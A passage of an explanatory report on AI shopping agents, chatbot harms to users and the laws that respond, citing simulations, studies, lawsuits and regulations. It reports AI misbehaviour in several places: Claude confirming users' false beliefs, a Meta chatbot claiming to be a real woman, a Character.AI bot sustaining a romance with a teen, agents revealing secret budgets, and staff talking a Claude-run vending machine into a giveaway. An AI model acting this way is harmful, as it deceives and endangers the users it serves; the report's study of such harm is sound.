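2. Huang and Xiao made copies of the market at that point. In some copies, half of the renters got an assistant, which in the main version could cancel the extra itself once the renter had approved its plan. A tenth of all renters never got one.
3. In one set of copies, sellers had to keep their prices and fees as they were. In another, they could change them, hide the fees better or make cancellation harder.
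4. After 24 periods, Huang and Xiao compared what renters had spent in the last eight with what the same renters spent in a copy without assistants.

The assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers could not respond and $8.70 when sellers could. About $5 of the $8.70 came from lower rental bills. The other $3.70 came from avoiding the $120 in taxi fares that renters without an assistant sometimes had to pay when they ran out of time to finish booking a car.

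Before running the full market, Huang and Xiao had forecast the results with a simpler version in which everyone followed fixed rules.

| Outcome once sellers had adapted | Forecast | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| Daily saving for assisted renters | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Extra daily spending by unassisted renters | $3.60 | $0.40 |
| Rise in the advertised daily price | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Share of lost fee income that sellers recovered | 66% | 55% |

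The predicted burden on unassisted renters did not appear. Their true change in spending could plausibly be anywhere from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. Sellers raised the advertised price but cut the fees, and by the end they charged no fees in about one case in five.

This result is not firmly settled. In the first ten markets, unassisted renters paid $1.70 more, a difference just distinguishable from zero. This extra cost disappeared only when Huang and Xiao added twenty more markets. Their paper includes results from those twenty, but it also states that they were still running when the researchers submitted it.

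The assistants helped renters mainly by getting tasks done. Unassisted renters read a contract on 82.5% of days but cancelled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. The figure was 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them and 93% with one that could only advise and remind them. Renters refuelled slightly less often when they had an assistant, which could not refuel for them.

Sellers could thwart the assistants by accepting cancellations only by phone. Assisted renters then cancelled in time in at most 13% of cases. Few sellers in the main simulation used such obstacles. Huang and Xiao think regulators should watch the cancellation step most closely, because a seller who blocks assistants there can keep charging the fee. An assistant that could make phone calls might get round the obstacle, unless the seller refused to deal with assistants.

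### Why simulated customers limit the result

Real people almost never read contracts. Huang and Xiao cite research that tracked online shoppers and found that between 0.1% and 1% of them opened a software licence. The simulated renters in their own study read contracts at least 80 times as often, and failed a realism test set in advance. Huang and Xiao went ahead despite this, and present their results as findings about customers who read a lot but fail to act.

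This matters most for unassisted people, because sellers have more reason to keep a hidden fee if nobody looks for it. In one variation, Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that did not read. Half of the sellers then obstructed cancellation, and unassisted renters spent $5.60 more a day. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, but it is in the direction that the model of hidden fees predicts.

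The results also depended on which AI model played the sellers. When Huang and Xiao swapped in a different model, sellers dropped their fees in 87% of cases. When the other model's family played every role, unassisted renters saved $4.70 a day. The simulation cannot show which model behaves more like a real rental company. Managers at a real company may be less likely than either model to drop a profitable fee.

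Real people might also get more or less from an assistant than the simulated ones did. The simulated renters nearly always carried out a plan they had approved, which may explain why advice worked almost as well as full delegation. Real people ignore a lot of advice, so an assistant that acts for them could have a bigger advantage over one that only advises. But few people would fail to book a car on one day in seven, so the $3.70 saving from completed bookings is probably too high. Huang and Xiao also cite a field experiment with real shoppers by Benjamin Lu, Daniel Markovits and colleagues, in which a tool that showed the full price at the start removed most of the overcharging caused by sellers who reveal fees one at a time. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can help its user, but weak evidence of how sellers would respond if half their customers had one.

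### What an agent reveals about its owner

An agent needs to know something about its user to shop well, and its behaviour can reveal what it knows. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested whether a seller could use an agent's behaviour to work out the most its user would pay. Their agent had 720 short conversations with a seller's agent about wireless headphones.

In half of the conversations, the buying agent had a description of the user but no budget. Alavi and Nozari wrote six descriptions, such as a consultant who takes long flights and wants strong noise cancellation, to suggest budgets ranging from $50 to $500. In the other half, the agent had the budget as a number, with strict instructions to keep it secret. Another AI model then read each conversation and guessed the most the user would pay.

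| What the agent knew | Rise in the guess when the true figure rose by $100 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the user | $100 | $48 |
| A secret budget | $21 | $92 |

The guesses were almost as good after Alavi and Nozari removed every mention of the user's job, lifestyle and finances from the conversations. The way the agent shops reveals information about the user. An agent acting for a student on a tight budget deliberates over a $40 price difference, while one acting for the consultant does not. Telling the agent to be discreet does not help much, because the agent never states the information that the seller works out.

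A seller could use such a guess to charge the consultant more than the student for the same headphones. Pricing algorithms that use purchase records can do the same, but here the information comes from the buyer's own AI agent.

Sellers may be able to learn less about real people than the experiment suggests. The "true" figure was the one the researchers had in mind when they wrote a description, but real consultants differ in what they will pay for headphones. The model may have guessed well because it shared the researchers' stereotypes. No seller in the experiment used a guess to set a price.

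Giving an agent a budget but no other personal details doesn't fully protect the user, because the weaker agents tested by Zhu and colleagues often told the seller the budget. Alavi and Nozari propose changing how delegation works, for instance by sending requests through an intermediary that hides the user's identity or by rotating the profiles that agents use. These changes would also make it harder for the agent to tailor its choices to the user. That could be acceptable when buying headphones but not when choosing a pension, where the right choice depends on the user's circumstances.

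### Whose agent is it?

The agents in these experiments may have been weak or indiscreet, but they all worked for their users. Many real agents will come from companies that also want to sell their users something. In May 2026 Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, an agent that recommends purchases using a customer's full shopping history. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives. Users also don't know whether its recommendations favour advertisers. This doesn't show that the agent puts other interests ahead of its users', but users could not easily tell if it did.

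In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect most early agents to serve the large internet companies that control them. Such an agent could learn as much about its user as a close friend knows, and use this to steer her purchases. She would also check less herself as she came to rely on it. Switching would be hard because a new agent would have to learn about her from scratch.

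One proposal is for "agent advocates", which would represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client. An advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform could watch it or change its instructions. It could compare offers from different sites and move the user to a better service with little effort on their part.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that for this to work, people need access to capable AI models that no platform controls, and to the computing power to run them. Agents would also need common technical standards and credentials that show who is responsible for them. Independent clearing houses could check transactions for fraud, collusion and manipulation. Regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking advocates.

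One suggestion is that a user could tell her agent to deal only with agents whose credentials certify that they are equally capable. This would have protected Haiku's users in Anthropic's market. But most large companies would probably use strong agents, so someone with a weak agent might have few large companies to buy from.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want a legal duty of loyalty instead of relying on people to choose the right agent. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, and would apply first in areas such as finance and health care. It has four parts:

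- The company must disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
- It must not let the agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that seriously harm their interests. An agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper, better one would break this rule.
- It may use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
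- The agent must get the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions.

They include disclosure but do not think it is enough. A user cannot judge a conflict of interest when she never sees the options the agent rejected, and she may have let the agent accept terms and conditions for her. Experiments with human advisers and sponsored chatbots support this doubt about disclosure.

The fourth part would protect people more from an agent's mistakes than from their own, because Holder would have agreed to pay Niamh. An agent that just follows instructions protects its user only from sellers she distrusts.

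### Cost, liability and the right to refuse

An advocate that runs on the user's own device is hard for a company to turn against that user, but it is also likely to be a small model. Zhu and colleagues worry about ordinary consumers with small models negotiating against merchants with large ones. A person with little money might therefore have to choose between a weak agent that acts in their interest and a strong one that is free because a platform profits from it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that, for some time, the most useful agents will need more computing power than people have at home. They suggest that governments help provide it, but do not estimate the cost.

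They also concede that nobody has solved the technical problem of making an agent reliably loyal. A company that starts out serving users may stop doing so once it has enough of them. Many people may prefer a platform's agent anyway, because it is convenient and comes from a company with good engineers and security. Earlier attempts to build decentralised alternatives to the big platforms have often failed.

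Genasci Smith and colleagues put the legal duty on companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. But they doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since users rarely notice that an agent has steered them and usually lose only a little each time. They would also require companies to report serious incidents, such as unauthorised actions and financial losses, to the Federal Trade Commission. Regulators could also have testers with known needs use an agent, much as researchers sent testers to financial advisers in Boston, and check what it buys for them.

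A duty of loyalty would not cover every loss. The Haiku agents in Anthropic's market got worse prices, but not because they were disloyal. To hold a company responsible for such losses, a court would need a separate standard of competence, and it is unclear how good an agent would have to be. Liability would also raise the cost of offering agents. When the law made American annuity sellers fiduciaries, savers got better returns but fewer firms entered the market. If the same happened with agents, some people might lose a mediocre free agent and have nothing to replace it.

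Even a loyal and capable agent is useless if sellers refuse to deal with it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, compare three ways of deciding who controls whether an agent may use a person's account:

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | It can protect its systems and other customers | It can also block agents to protect its profits |
| The user | Agents compete to serve users, and platforms cannot shut them out | Agent companies may neglect risks that fall on other people |
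| A certification scheme | Platforms must accept agents that meet the standard and can refuse others | Someone has to set and check the standard |

They favour certifying agents. To qualify, an agent would need its user's permission, which the user could withdraw at any time. It would also have to keep records that others can check, limit how heavily it uses the site and take only the data it needs. They base this on an economic model and simulations that they describe as illustrative, not on a working scheme. The model also assumes that a platform can have good reasons to refuse an agent. For example, agents may weaken the signals a shop uses to detect fraud, or expose other people's messages.

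Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in an American court over an agent in Perplexity's browser, Comet, that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon says the agent is a security risk and, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, accuses Perplexity of disguising it as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising. A judge barred the agent from Amazon in March 2026.

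On 4 August a federal appeals court lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that this was the first ruling at that level on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The court held that Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's site, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under an anti-hacking law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court as saying that a ban "would impair consumer choice". The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the lawsuit continues.

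The ruling helps people who want to use their own agent, but it concerns only what counts as unlawful access. It does not require Amazon or any other seller to make its site usable by agents, or forbid the phone-only cancellation that stopped the assistants in the rental market.

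## Deployed AI systems, recorded harm and the law

Researchers do not observe most people's conversations with AI systems, so evidence of harm to users comes from crime complaints, lawsuits and conversation logs that usually only the developer can see.

### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began labelling complaints about online crime that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the first year's totals:

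| 2025 | All complaints | From people aged 60 or over | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | 3,143 | 14.1% |
| Losses in those complaints | $893 million | $352 million | 39.5% |
| Complaints of every kind | 1,008,597 | 201,266 | 20.0% |
| Losses in complaints of every kind | $20.9 billion | $7.7 billion | 37.1% |

The true shares are probably higher, because giving an age is optional and more than a fifth of all complaints did not include one. People who gave their age as 60 or over lost an average of $112,000 per complaint that mentioned AI, compared with $28,000 for everyone else.

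The label records what people told the FBI, not a finding that criminals used AI. It would fit a complaint like that of James, the retiree who put his savings into "AI robots", even if his swindlers used no AI, but would not cover a victim who never suspected that a program was writing to her.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost over $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap between the two figures would look the same if most of these criminals did not use AI.

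Children hardly appear in the figures. People aged 17 or under made 355 complaints that mentioned AI and lost about $356 each. Lawmakers have acted to protect children in response to cases involving attachment and self-harm, which financial losses do not measure.

### Users who hand over their judgement

Some harm never leads to a complaint because the user is satisfied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead users to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

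To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe. The larger model also rated how vulnerable the user seemed and looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret over a message that Claude had drafted.

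| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% | 300 |

These shares are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day in the first row. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

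The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation carried such a risk and showed signs of actual harm. Emotional attachment to Claude and treating it as an authority had the strongest links with actual harm. This does not prove that vulnerability was the cause, because people in a crisis may bring harder questions, and the same model judged both vulnerability and harm from the same text.

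Claude rarely invented the falsehoods; more often it agreed too readily with what users already believed, or claimed to know what somebody else was thinking. Users usually asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back. These conversations were very different from Holder's with Niamh because nobody had told Claude to sell the users anything. Claude was more like a well-meaning adviser who shares his client's mistake.

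Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not their own. Training a model on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. However, in a test with invented prompts, a scoring model of the kind used in training neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged harmful answers.

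Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in low figures. The paper lists two of its four researchers as Anthropic staff, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. The team did publish its prompts so that others could repeat the method. It also reported a finding unfavorable to the company, that risky conversations became more common among the rated ones during 2025, though this increase may partly come from changes in who leaves ratings.

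Claude's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-step scale. Claude also judged each conversation separately, so it would miss harm that built up over weeks, or regret that the user expressed only to a friend. The rates may well be higher on apps built for companionship.

### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had designed the app to make children dependent, that a chatbot had kept up a romantic and sexual relationship with her son, and that the app did not get him help when he spoke of suicide.

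In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused the death. Conway did allow Garcia to sue over the app's design as a defective product, and said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

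The second case involved Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. In March 2025 he set off to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot run by Meta on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot had told him that it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. His family tried to dissuade him, and the police said they could not stop him. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died three days later.

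Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the case in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (2025). The family gave him the messages, so there is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. No court has decided whether Meta was responsible for the retiree's death. A notice at the top of the chat said that the messages were generated by AI, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen.

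More claims may now reach a court. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. The states relied on ordinary consumer protection laws, which do not mention AI, and their allegations are so far unproven.

### What Article 5 forbids

The European Union has a law aimed directly at manipulation by AI. Article 5 of its AI Act contains two relevant bans, which took effect on 2 February 2025, as Evans and Nance, in *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*, note. To show that a company broke the ban on harmful manipulation, an authority has to prove that:

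1. the company sold, supplied or used an AI system in the EU;
2. the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
3. the aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
4. this led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
5. the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

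The other ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must again show that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm, but it does not have to identify a deceptive technique. An AI system that picked out people who could not pay their rent and pressed expensive loans on them might therefore break the law even if it stated every fee truthfully.

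The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that an authority does not have to prove intent, because an effect is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also reads the manipulation ban as applying even when nobody meant to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. The ban could therefore cover a sales system that learned manipulative tactics by itself.

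Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which go through the elements of the bans one by one. According to the law firm Wiggin, the guidelines include chatbots that impersonate other people as an example of systems that could be illegal. The bans do not cover "lawful persuasion". Arthur Cox contrasts personalised recommendations from a transparent algorithm, which are allowed, with images flashed too quickly for the customer to notice. A chatbot that gives only true facts but hides that it earns a commission falls between these two cases.

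The chatbot that sold savers the worse of two funds shows how hard this could be to prove. It cut the share of people who chose the better fund from 64% to 34%. It therefore misled about 30 people in every 100, but another 36 would have chosen the worse fund anyway, and nobody can tell whether a particular saver who chose it was misled. The article also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so an authority could try to rely on such a comparison. It would still need to show significant harm, and the savers in the experiment lost only pennies.

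The guidelines also exclude loneliness from the vulnerability ban because anyone can experience it, although they accept that a temporary state such as being deeply in debt can count as a social or economic situation. Under that reading, a companion chatbot that exploited a widower's loneliness would not break the vulnerability ban, but it could still break the manipulation ban. The guidelines do not bind judges, and Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

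National authorities enforce both bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. No fine under either ban is publicly known. In the best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot, Italy's data protection authority used older law in 2025 to fine the American maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the app had no effective way to keep children out.

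Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that authorities have the expertise and money to supervise AI agents. Responsibility is also split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Most of the EU AI Act's other duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, which many agents are not. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or later.

AI agents may create another gap in the law. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how staff at the Wall Street Journal talked an office vending machine run by Claude into giving away a PlayStation 5. If a seller's AI tricked a customer's agent in the same way, the customer would lose money, but it is unclear whether Article 5 would apply, because no person's behaviour would have been distorted.

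### New York, California and China

New York's new law avoids some of these problems of proof by banning specific behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists what a chatbot may no longer do with anyone under 18, including:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions;
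- imply that it has a personal relationship with the child or is an authority figure;
- use flattery, or ask emotional questions that go beyond what the child raised;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
- use what it learned about the child's health or personal life in an earlier session.

An enforcer can check compliance with most of these rules by reading the conversation, without proving that the child suffered harm or would have behaved differently. The definition covers most general chatbots. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) gives ChatGPT as an example.

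Some of the act's terms are vague. It does not define flattery, and a tutor that tells a child "good question" could arguably break the rule. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Boston 25 News that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. Their challenge would be stronger if higher courts decided that a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question Conway left open.

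The rule on memory stops a company from using a child's confessions to keep the child talking, but it might also stop a chatbot from taking into account that the child spoke of suicide a week earlier.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, companies must also give a reminder every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, saying it might amount to a complete ban on their use by minors. In September 2026 he signed a stricter law that requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit, according to Boston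 25 News.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 focused more on adults than the American laws do. It would have required companies to watch for signs of emotional dependence in users of any age and to remind users to take a break after two hours. It would also have required companies to help older users name an emergency contact, and barred them from letting a chatbot pose as an older user's relative. Watching for dependence means analysing people's private feelings, which is especially worrying where the state can demand the data.

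| Law | In force since | Whom it protects | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | February 2025 | Everyone, with a separate ban on exploiting some vulnerabilities | National authorities |
| New York, first companion law | November 2025 | All users of AI companions | Attorney general |
| California, companion law | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
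| China, human-like services | July 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Regulators |
| New York, law on minors | From January 2027 | Under-18s and anyone not confirmed as an adult | Attorney general |

### Whom an age limit misses

Age limits are easy to enforce because a company can check a user's age without judging their state of mind. The old rule that lets minors undo their contracts has the same advantage. But Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18, so nearly all the severely vulnerable people in its study were presumably adults, whom a law on minors would not have protected.

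New York's law covers some adults by accident. Companies must follow the rules for every user they have not confirmed as an adult, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. In New York, a chatbot therefore could not have told a man like Wongbandue that it was a woman until he proved his age.

New York's earlier law covers adults but requires less. According to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, companies must refer users who talk of suicide to a crisis service and tell all users, at the start and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. These reminders are a form of disclosure, and disclosure has protected people poorly in other markets. Wongbandue's chatbot also carried a notice but then contradicted it.

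Checking ages also has drawbacks. Adults have to show a document, let software estimate their age from their face, or accept the restricted version. If a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are children, and its check is wrong 5% of the time, it will treat 5 children as adults and 45 adults as children. Stored documents can also leak. In 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity document photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to prove their age. New York tries to limit this risk. El Cronista reports that companies must offer at least one method that does not rely only on a government document, and must delete the data after using it. They face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

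Xu and colleagues propose that chatbots respond to signs of vulnerability in the conversation itself, whatever the user's age, and drop the assessment when the situation changes. This would reach a newly bereaved 50-year-old, but accuracy is a problem. Suppose one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable person, and a detector flags 90% of these people and 1% of everyone else. In 30,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag 299. That may be acceptable if the chatbot is only more careful with the people it flags, but not if it blocks them from using it. A company could also use the same detector to find people to exploit.

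Lawmakers could avoid both kinds of check by applying a few of New York's bans to everyone. Xu and colleagues warn that broad restrictions take away support that some lonely people value and drive them to unregulated chatbots. That is a good argument against banning warmth or companionship for adults, but a much weaker one against a rule that stops chatbots from claiming to be human when a user sincerely asks, because people could still have a companion or a role-playing game.

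There is no published outcome data for any of these laws. The EU's bans have been in force longest, but there is no evaluation of whether they reduced manipulation. California's law does not require companies to start reporting on their suicide procedures until July 2027. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents before China's rules began. This shows that the rules changed what companies offered, but not whether users were better off. New York's law may allow a better test. If companies apply it only there, researchers could compare teenagers in New York with those in neighbouring states, or 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, before and after January 2027.
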